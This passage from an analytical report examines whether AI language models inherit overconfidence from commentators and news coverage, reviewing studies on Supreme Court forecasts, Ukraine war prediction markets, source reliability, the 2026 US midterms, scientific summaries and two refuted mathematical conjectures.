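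This is weak evidence against the idea that models simply repeat what journalists expect. Always picking the petitioner would have given the same winner. Each tool ran only once, on one case, and the tools may share an underlying model. They worked from the transcript, and unless they ignored their instructions they would not have seen the Associated Press report, which came out long after most models' training data ended. The report's wording, "seemed inclined," wasn't especially confident either. The prompt asked each tool to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, but the National Law Review didn't publish the ratings, so we can't tell from this test whether the tools were overconfident.

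The Trump administration lost *Trump v. Barbara*, the birthright citizenship case, as commentators had confidently predicted. *Courting No Favor* (Garrow, 2026) describes Roberts's majority opinion as a powerful vindication of the Fourteenth Amendment's framers and Thomas as the lead dissenter. A model that had absorbed the commentators' confidence would have forecast the outcome very well. Feldman notes that the line-up of justices was harder to predict, and that justices from both ideological blocs supported the judgment.

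*Barbara* is also useful because commentary on the case conflicted with the general picture of a partisan Court. Commentators predicted that the administration would lose, while the general picture suggests that six Republican appointees would side with a Republican president. A model that confidently predicted a 6-3 win for Trump would have been following the general picture. One that predicted a loss could have learned this from the commentary, or could have read the briefs well. *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case from the same term, doesn't allow this comparison because the commentary and the general picture agreed. Fox News reported that the conservative majority seemed ready to weaken the Voting Rights Act, and the decision went in that direction.

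Stillwell and Harrington's models forecast all three cases, and their answers on *Barbara* would be more useful than an overall accuracy figure. But *Barbara* is only one case, and adding only cases with surprising outcomes, such as *Chatrie*, would bias the test.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers should first collect a model's probabilities for complete line-ups of the justices. They could then check whether those probabilities remain too extreme after correcting for the model's lean towards party-line rulings. Forecasts of the winner would also help, because a model could be wrong about how often the justices split and still be perfectly calibrated about who wins.

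The next step is to vary what the model sees and how researchers ask. The possible causes of the lean predict different results:

| Possible cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Commentary | Among cases with similar stakes and similar briefs, the lean is stronger where more commentators predicted a party-line split |
| Past rulings | The lean shrinks when the prompt includes recent figures on how often the justices split |
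| Briefs | The lean shrinks when the model gets only a neutral statement of the legal question |
| Guessing vote by vote | The lean shrinks when the prompt asks for the probability of each line-up |

The second result would not fully rule out commentary as a cause. Accurate figures might correct an error the model learned from pundits just as well as one it learned from old cases. The first comparison is therefore the most important. It is also the hardest, because it requires a record of what commentators predicted before each ruling.

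Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, developed a method that researchers could adapt to this report's question. They asked eight models for their opinions on 32 Supreme Court cases, then searched public training corpora for documents about the same disputes. Another model, Llama 3 70B, rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favor). The opinions of two OLMo models correlated with those in documents from Dolma, the corpus they trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. For most of the models, opinions did not correlate significantly with those of Americans in surveys.

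This is the most direct evidence that models pick up legal opinions from their training text, but it concerns what the Court should do, not what it will do. The correlation also may not depend on training on Dolma itself, since six of the eight models correlated significantly with it, including some that may never have trained on it. Because a language model rated the documents, any political leaning it shares with the other models could have raised the correlations. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with human ones, with a correlation of 0.68 on a sample of 80 documents.

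To study forecasts, researchers would keep only documents written before each ruling and record what the writers predicted and how certain they sounded. They could then test whether a model trained on that text gives more extreme probabilities in the cases where the writers were most certain, after controlling for which side the writers favored. A single term has too few cases, so the study would need a series of open models with different training cut-offs, each tested on rulings made after its cut-off.

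Human forecasts with recorded dates would help to match cases by difficulty. FantasySCOTUS has collected predictions since 2009. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited people to compete against language models on some of the term's most consequential cases. SCOTUSbot imitates each justice using their votes, speeches and writings, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. The comparison also needs the tax and bankruptcy cases that few pundits mention, because nearly all headline cases attract confident commentary.

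## Political questions: what models learned in training and what they read in the news

Chatbots often search the news before answering a question about an election or a war. If a model's forecast matches the press's expectations, the model may have learned those expectations in pretraining or just read them in the articles it was given. The absorption argument is mainly about pretraining, so a matching forecast supports it only if the model would have given a similar forecast without the articles.

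Asking a model the same question with and without the articles helps show where its forecast came from, but not perfectly, because articles contain facts as well as opinions. A model may raise its forecast of a ceasefire after reading ten articles because columnists expect one or because the articles report that talks have begun.

### Forecasts about the war in Ukraine

Khandoga and colleagues made this comparison on 111 Polymarket questions from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 asked whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date, and 46 concerned diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions. At about eight points in the life of each market, the models predicted what its price would be up to a week later. They did so with different amounts of information, which produced about 93,000 predictions:

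| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Price only | A description of the market and its current price |
| Chart | The same, plus a chart of past prices |
| News | Description and price, plus English-language articles |
| All English-language material | Description, price, chart, articles, a war map and comments by Polymarket traders |
| Ukrainian sources added | All of the above, plus Ukrainian casualty reports, defense news and military bloggers |

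For three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, the training data ended before the outcomes. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as a control because its training data included the outcomes. The next table shows how far, in percentage points, each of the other three overestimated the chance of Russian capture compared with the market price a week later.

| Model | Price only | All English-language material | Ukrainian sources added |
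|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The English-language material clearly increased the lean of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, while the change for Flash could be due to chance. Ukrainian sources reduced the lean slightly in all three.

Khandoga and colleagues attribute the lean in the first column to training data. If they are right, more than half of the final lean was there before the models read any news. But the models were also given the current price, so this column doesn't measure only what they learned in training. They may simply have stayed close to that price while prices fell. Only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes", and Polymarket's prices overestimated Russian capture by an average of 3.5 points, so prices must generally have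 fallen as deadlines approached. Suppose a market stands at 10% today and at 8% next week because the front hasn't moved. A model that repeats today's price will be 2 points too high, whatever it learned about Russia in training. Khandoga and colleagues use this kind of no-change forecast as a baseline for accuracy, but they don't report its lean. The control model leaned by only 0.35 points, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model with information about the outcomes can also predict which prices will fall.

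There is stronger evidence that the supplied material added to the lean. The models saw the same current price with and without that material, so falling prices can't explain the difference.

The models' bias is measured relative to Polymarket's prices, while Polymarket's bias is measured relative to what happened. The figures of 2.0 points for the models without news and 3.5 for Polymarket therefore don't support Khandoga and colleagues' claim that the models were less biased. If the two gaps add up, the models overestimated Russian capture by about 5.5 points without news and 6.9 points with the English-language material.

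When the English-language material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The control model did no better than the others, and Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the text caused the errors, not the models' ignorance of the outcomes. They compare these error rates with 50%, which is too low a baseline when prices are mostly falling, because even random upward pushes would then be wrong more than half the time, and about equally often for every model.

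The added material didn't reduce accuracy on the diplomatic questions and slightly improved Flash's, so news doesn't seem to confuse the models in general. However, the loss of accuracy on the territorial questions wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, which weakens the contrast. Adding Ukrainian military sources helped on the territorial questions but raised the error of both Gemini 2.5 models on the diplomatic questions by about 6%.

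News articles also account for only part of the increase in error on territorial questions. Khandoga and colleagues express each model's average error as a percentage above or below that of the no-change forecast. Articles alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error by 2.4 percentage points on this measure, while the full set of material raised it by 12. For Flash and GPT-5-mini, articles alone produced about three-fifths of the increase. The chart alone added little error, so the rest must come from the map, the traders' comments or the combination.

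The two Gemini 2.5 models share their training data, but the English-language material moved Pro almost five times as far as Flash. How a model responds to the press's expectations therefore depends on more than its pretraining. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that Pro's longer reasoning amplifies what it reads, although this comparison covers only one pair of models.

Only about 5% of the territorial markets resolved "yes", so a well-informed forecast would usually have been close to zero. A lean towards capture moved the forecasts closer to 50%, which made them underconfident in "no" rather than overconfident. The study didn't measure how certain the articles sounded, or separate reports of past events from predictions.

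### What added articles do to a forecast

In one test, a model apparently picked up the press's degree of confidence about tariffs. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked it whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered "no" with 85% confidence. When given headlines from late April and May suggesting that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence. Tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline.

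The model's second answer was wrong and less confident than its first, though Karkar and Chopra call it overconfident. A probability of 65% is close to what many people mean by "likely", so the model may have accepted what the headlines said. It also did not account for the question asking about tariffs above 150%, so a rise to exactly 150% would not have been enough.

The example illustrates a failure and isn't typical. Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 market questions, with and without up to ten news excerpts from before each question opened. This is the average accuracy of the four models:

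| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News made almost no difference on politics and slightly reduced accuracy on geopolitics. Each subject had only 25 questions, so one more mistake lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points, and the political differences could easily be due to chance.

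The study's calibration figures are less useful, because some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. A probability on the correct side of 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25, and one on the wrong side at most 1. The worst possible score at that accuracy is therefore 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of the model's confidence in "no" probably went into the calculation as a probability of "yes", the same fault that spoiled several results in Nel's Kalshi test.

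A larger test found a much bigger effect on small models. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 500 settled questions from prediction platforms, of which 15% resolved "yes". Its system searched 17.4 million news articles, kept the relevant ones from the 60 days before each forecast, and summarized them for the model. The average forecast was 0.20 on questions for which the system kept no articles and 0.46 on questions with three to five articles.

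Those are different questions, and events that attract more coverage may also be more likely to happen. Lu and Zhang also ran two models on the same questions with and without the search, which is a fairer comparison:

| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no articles | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with articles | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no articles | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.27 |
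| Hermes-3-8B, with articles | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.33 |

Always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.127, better than either model. The articles helped both models slightly in telling likely events from unlikely ones, but that gain was small compared with the general rise in their forecasts.

The square of the average lean is one component of the Brier score, so it can be used to calculate how much of the damage came from the lean towards "yes". For Qwen, this component rose from (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116. This increase in directional bias accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in Qwen's Brier score. Its average forecast ended up near 50%.

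A model could become overconfident on these questions even without reading confident commentary. Newspapers write about a possible ceasefire or resignation far more often than they report that nothing is about to change, and a search for the event in the question will find the articles that mention it. A reader who treats every relevant article as evidence for "yes" will overestimate the probability of most events, even if every article is accurate and hedged. Lu and Zhang found that the forecaster was badly wrong where genuine coverage pointed to the wrong answer, as with reports of an apology letter from Zelenskyy to Trump. They suspect that it treats any article on the topic as strong evidence.

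These models are tiny by current standards, and better systems can benefit greatly from news, as the Bridgewater forecaster did. The articles a model is given can therefore correct what it learned in training as well as distort it.

### Whether models discount unreliable sources

A sensible reader of commentary gives more weight to people with good records, and the models in the Ukraine study sometimes seemed to do this. They tended to write that Russia "claims" something, and they predicted the direction of price movements correctly 62% of the time when they cited Russian officials, against 52% when they didn't. When they cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that publishes detailed accounts of the fighting, they were right 51% of the time, against 62% when they didn't. The models may have discounted the officials' claims but trusted the think tank too much, though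 they may also have cited the think tank more often on harder questions.

Controlled experiments suggest that models hardly take a particular news outlet's reliability into account. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. They then told the model that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their professional reliability ratings. Over nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and only 0.03 with its reliability.

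Both correlations are tiny. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the models shifted more in response to the more reliable one only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate the sites' reliability, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with professional ones, so the models had some information about the sites' reputations. But they made little use of it. Even after they rated a site, the correlation between its reliability and their changes of mind rose only to 0.09.

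These were questions of fact, and a model that learned the correct answer in training can reasonably ignore a site that contradicts it. Nobody knows who will win next month's election, so a model forecasting the result has to rely more on its sources. A preference for popular sources would be a particular problem with political commentary, because Tetlock found that the pundits the media favor are worse forecasters on average.

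Models show much clearer preferences among sources when they have no other way to judge which facts are right. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, place or organization, each attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The facts were equally plausible and the models couldn't know the answer, which may be why the source mattered much more than in the test with real news sites.

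Repetition was enough to reverse this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's version, although the second copy added no information. Schuster and colleagues then compared different ways of showing support for the social media version:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 34 points |
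| Two tables from the same user | 30 points |
| One table naming both users | 6 points |

The models responded to repeated text much more than to the number of people behind it. Telling them that repetition shouldn't influence their answer helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

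If this applies to forecasts, a prediction that many sites copy could outweigh a better one that appears once. News searches return many copies. In the Ukraine study, about 12% of the articles came from aggregators such as Yahoo and AOL, which republish other outlets' stories. But the experiment used identical tables, and nobody has tested whether columns that make the same prediction in different words have the same effect.

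Even a source with no credibility can influence a model's answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a line to exam questions saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct. All three hints made small reasoning models more likely to choose that answer. The professor's hint had the largest effect, and the friend's and the dog's had about the same effect as each other. The two models Guo and colleagues tested were also more likely to choose the suggested answer when the source was described as right 25% of the time, which is chance on a four-option question, or as never right, which should have made the answer less likely. Explicit warnings weakened the effect of untrustworthy hints but did not remove it.

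All these experiments concern text that a model reads when it answers. Pretraining could work differently, because the model sees many statements from the same source and can learn how well they fit with everything else. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first released in 2023, tested this in three steps:

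1. They trained a model on statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers, and those from the other never did.
2. They trained the same model on new statements from both sources, this time with no questions or answers.
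3. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model was better at answering questions about aliases that came from the reliable source. Nothing in the second step rewarded it for this, so it must have learned in the first step to take more from that source.

This supports the objection that a model can predict text well without accepting what the average author says. If the same thing happens in pretraining, a model could learn less from columnists whose predictions keep failing. But the effect was small, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data in which one source was always right and the other always wrong. When they made the sources equally reliable, the model stopped favoring either. Most pundits in the Hamilton College sample had accuracy indistinguishable from chance, so a model might learn very little from their records. In one test, the model also learned more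 from a source it had not seen before than from the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

A chatbot's choice of sources can also depend on the user. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results the same and varying only the stored notes about the user. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources that spread misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. Hagar measured citations rather than forecasts, but the results suggest that two people could ask the same model about the same election and get answers based on different commentary.

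### The 2026 midterm elections

The midterms are a recent case with both confident commentary and model forecasts on record. On November 3, Democrats won the House, as nearly every forecaster expected, and the Senate, which had been much less certain. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final odds of a Democratic Senate as 76% from Polymarket, 82% from the Silver Bulletin, about 50% from The Economist, and 79% from Morris's own FiftyPlusOne model.

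Some conservative commentators expressed no such doubt. In *MAGA Pundits Humiliated as Bold Poll Predictions Implode*, Kimmins (2026) recalls that Clay Travis, founder of the website OutKick, predicted Republican Senate victories in Texas, Michigan, Ohio, Iowa and Maine, and easy ones in Kansas and South Carolina. Democrats won all seven. The former Trump adviser George Papadopoulos boasted of having predicted the 2024 election perfectly and published a map with a 53–47 Republican majority. Kimmins picked these people because they were wrong, so the examples don't show how accurate commentators were in general. The seven missed races also amount to something closer to a single mistake, because a national swing affects them all.

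Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, David Wheeler, who writes the political newsletter American Muckrakers, asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to predict the results. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (2026), he reports that he first told them to consult the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, and all ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. When he took this material away, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

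The test was informal, but it separates training from retrieval more directly than most published studies of political forecasts. The chatbots agreed with the markets when they had current information, which isn't surprising since Wheeler had told them to read the markets. Most gave an answer without current information that must have come largely from training.

That answer may have rested on the electoral map, which was the main argument when six models discussed the election in Opper's *What is the most likely outcome of the 2026 U.S. midterm elections?*, published by an AI company before the vote. Most of the Republican seats up for election were in strongly Republican states, so Democrats would need several difficult victories. All six models predicted a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, and none cited a source. Their predictions were not fully independent, because three of the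 models changed their answers after reading the others'.

The pundits Travis and Papadopoulos made their claims in the last two days before the election, so those claims can't have caused these predictions. Travis, at least, also made a different argument, that the polls were biased against Republicans. The models could have learned the argument about the map from earlier election coverage, which would count as absorbing the press's expectations, or they could have worked it out from past results in each state.

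Being wrong about the Senate doesn't make the models overconfident, either. Wheeler asked for a single answer without hedging, so his test contains no probabilities. Morris reports that Polymarket's odds of a Democratic Senate averaged only 52% from late May to election day, so a forecast that leaned slightly Republican would have been reasonable for much of the campaign. Claude Fable 5, one of the six models, called a Democratic takeover "possible in a wave scenario but clearly less probable". Gemini 3.1 Pro was bolder in another of the company's discussions, where Opper records it as calling a Democratic majority "highly unlikely" because Texas and Ohio were too Republican. Democrats won both states.

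Some of the errors came from out-of-date information, which more cautious commentary in the training data would not have fixed. In a poll of 23 models, Opper quotes Claude Haiku 4.5 as reasoning that Republicans would probably gain because a Democrat was president. When Opper's models had search results, including polls from late May, their answers changed in both direction and tone. In Opper's *who will win the midterms 2026?*, eight models agreed that Democrats had an early advantage but that nobody could yet name a winner.

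Search results don't guarantee a good answer, though. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four leading chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

A better election test would record each model's probabilities for every race at regular intervals, both with and without web access. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a study of the 2024 US election that did part of this. Researchers repeatedly asked online and offline versions of models questions, including some about possible outcomes. To test the effect of commentary, they would also need to run the online versions with only polls and factual reports, and separately with opinion columns added.

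## Scientific questions: lost caveats and unexpected results

Scientific findings usually start with more caveats than political predictions do. Researchers might report that a drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in teenagers, then spend a page on the trial's limits. The abstract includes the result and perhaps one of those limits. A press officer or journalist then writes that the drug works. Models can learn from all of these texts, but many full papers are behind paywalls, so the shorter versions may make up more of a model's training data. The model may then drop another caveat when it answers a question about the drug.

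An overconfident answer can therefore come from two different errors. Suppose a finding has a 60% chance of holding up when other researchers repeat the study:

| How the source states the finding | Model's probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously, implying about 60% | 90% | The model dropped the source's caveats |
| Flatly, implying about 90% | 90% | The model trusted an overconfident source |
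| Flatly, implying about 90% | 60% | The model discounted an overconfident source |

Only the second row shows inherited overconfidence. In the first, the model's answer is more confident than its source. The same answer could be either error, depending on whether the model learned the finding from the full paper or from a bolder abstract.

### Hedging in papers and abstracts

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether abstracts are bolder. He used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to check up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals for hedges such as "might" and boosters such as "clearly" or "prove", and to rate the strength of each article's claims from 1 to 10.

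Almost all articles in most of the journals contained hedges. Hedges were less common in an electronics journal and a mathematics journal, perhaps because proofs don't need them. Boosters were more common where hedges were rarer. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences.

The model then identified each article's main result and rated how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles had all three ratings. In six of the eight journals, authors made their weakest claims in the discussion. They made their strongest claims in the abstract in some of these journals, including the healthcare and chemistry journals, and in the conclusion in others. In the humanities and social science journals, authors were about equally confident in all three sections.

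A model trained only on the abstracts of medical papers would therefore be exposed to bolder claims than one also trained on the discussions. But Thelwall didn't test how such training affects a model's answers. The model that rated the abstracts was given the whole article, which may have affected its ratings. He also didn't compare its ratings with human ones, arguing that a model's interpretation of the text is what matters here. Strong claims are overconfident only if they fail more often than their wording implies, which the study didn't examine. For example, chemists may make stronger claims than sociologists because results in chemistry hold up more often.

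### Summaries that go further than the paper

Models also remove caveats when summarizing a text they have been given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The researchers classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, reported the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

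The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
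| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and nobody knows why. All of these models are now old.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its versions produced summaries that differed significantly in breadth from the original abstracts. This recommendation is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had only one fewer broad conclusion than those of ChatGPT-4.5, a model they count as overgeneralizing. When Claude 3.7's summaries differed in breadth from the abstracts, they were broader 22 times and narrower twice, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

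They also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad conclusions, but this is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood when broad conclusions are common. For Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts, the paper reports 39 times, although the table shows a rise from 20 to 89, or about four and a half times.

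The models had the cautious text in their prompts, so this is the first kind of error. The habit could still come from training text, because earlier studies found that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralize too. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this, and also that human raters may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers. Training text alone is unlikely to explain the results. Claude 2 and Llama 2 came out in the same year and were presumably trained on much of the same web text, yet Llama 2 produced more than twice as many broad conclusions. Removing most of the randomness from a model's output also cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, without changing what it had learned.

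Broad conclusions also aren't necessarily overconfident. Many of those in the study contained words such as "suggests" or "may", and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were true.

### Predicting experiments and replications

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models and human experts predict experimental results. It used 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. The 15 models, tested without web access, got between 14% and 26% right, and experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%.

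On a scale of 1 to 5, models and experts also rated their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and often rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

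Sehwag and colleagues call the experts well calibrated, but the experts gave ratings out of 5, not probabilities. The results do show that the experts, unlike the models, could tell which of their answers to trust. They could do this only for a minority of questions, because with an overall accuracy of 20%, at most about a fifth of their answers can have been in the group that was 80% correct. The models also did better on the questions that experts rated as feasible to predict, so some outcomes were easier for them, but their ratings didn't reflect this.

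Commentators are unlikely to have caused this overconfidence, since few would have predicted the results of such specialized experiments. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points but hardly changed their confidence. In the 2024 neuroscience study, by contrast, models' confidence rose with their accuracy, perhaps because the researchers measured it without asking the models to state it.

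Replications are a better test of whether models trust overconfident sources. Papers often report effects that don't appear when the study is repeated with new data, so a model that trusted papers too much would predict too many successful replications. But no published study seems to compare how well calibrated language models and human experts are when predicting replications, and the nearest studies measure other things.

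Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models play the participants in 14 social science studies, nine of which had replicated. They checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's predicted replications that were correct with the share of actual replications it predicted. If they calculated it this way, predicting that all 14 would replicate would have scored 78%.

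In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran prediction markets on 30 replications whose results were not yet public. People traded alongside programs simpler than language models. Like Stiglitz's Supreme Court forecaster, these programs learned from outcomes rather than people's claims, in this case the results of 402 earlier replications. In most fields the mixed markets did at least as well as the programs alone, though each field had only five studies. Chakravorti and colleagues also note that large groups of human forecasters have calibration problems too, so experts are an imperfect standard.

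In a third study, models reanalyzed the original data instead of predicting new results. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* that the models reached the same conclusion as the original study 95% of the time, compared with 83% for human analysts. The models' high agreement rate could be due to good analysis or to a tendency to confirm published claims.

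### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

Outcomes are clearer in mathematics than in replication studies, which can fail by chance. A proof or counterexample settles a conjecture permanently, and in 2026 AI models helped refute two famous conjectures.

The first concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$ and is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$.

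Most experts had expected the conjecture to be true. Nine mathematicians discuss the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon describes Erdős's view as the common belief. Timothy Gowers writes that he had thought the conjecture quite unlikely to be false, and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into looking for a proof, partly because Erdős believed the conjecture so consistently. But Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to construct a counterexample.

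The experts also had evidence for the conjecture. Mathematicians had proved that it holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane (OpenAI, 2026). If a model gave the conjecture a 90% chance, that estimate might have been based on the experts' confidence or on the same evidence the experts had.

The model that found the counterexample doesn't seem to have been held back by the consensus. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, reports that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. This is weak evidence that the model doubted the conjecture, because the conjecture is false and any successful attempt had to involve looking for a counterexample. Mathematicians also sometimes look for counterexamples to statements they think are probably true.

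The second conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables he had found using Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. The conjecture is also false for more than three variables, but remains open for two.

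Mathematicians' expectations are less clear in this case. A *New Scientist* article reprinted by Human Progress says that academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture. But a 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article, hosted on the mirror site Knowledge (XXG), says that the mathematician Arno van den Essen reported suspicions that it was false for large numbers of variables.

There appears to be no record of an earlier model giving a probability for either conjecture. The closest is an exchange in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog. Two days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample. Claude, which had no information about the counterexample, replied that the problem was still open and that mathematicians were divided, but gave no probability of its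 own.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, recorded a model's probabilities for a different question, whether it could resolve a conjecture. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and 87 remained after they removed unclear and already solved problems. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% and resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. Its probabilities still contained some information, because it resolved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%.

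The request probably inflated these figures. A model that has to list 100 problems may assign 50% just to fill the list, and 42 of the 87 had probabilities between 50% and 59%. Choosing problems by their estimated chances also favors those whose chances the model has overestimated. But confident commentary is an unlikely cause, because half of the problems on the original list were lesser-known, and pundits don't predict which of those a particular model will solve.

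Researchers can still use the two refuted conjectures to test what models absorb, by asking models whose training ended before May 2026 how likely each conjecture is to be true. If the models' confidence reflects the balance of expert opinion, they should be confident that the unit distance conjecture is true and give a probability closer to 50% for the Jacobian conjecture. If they tend to be confident whatever the question, they should be about equally sure of their answers on both.

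Two questions are far too few, but there are many more open conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 of them, taken from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and the models resolved 147. Most of the 492 had probably attracted little commentary for models to absorb, so they could be compared with famous conjectures, just as obscure court cases could be compared with famous ones. The resolved conjectures may not be typical, though. If counterexamples are easier to find than proofs, a larger share of the resolved conjectures will be false than of the full set. A model that was calibrated on all 492 would then look overconfident on the 147.

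## How to test the claim with outcomes that surprised commentators

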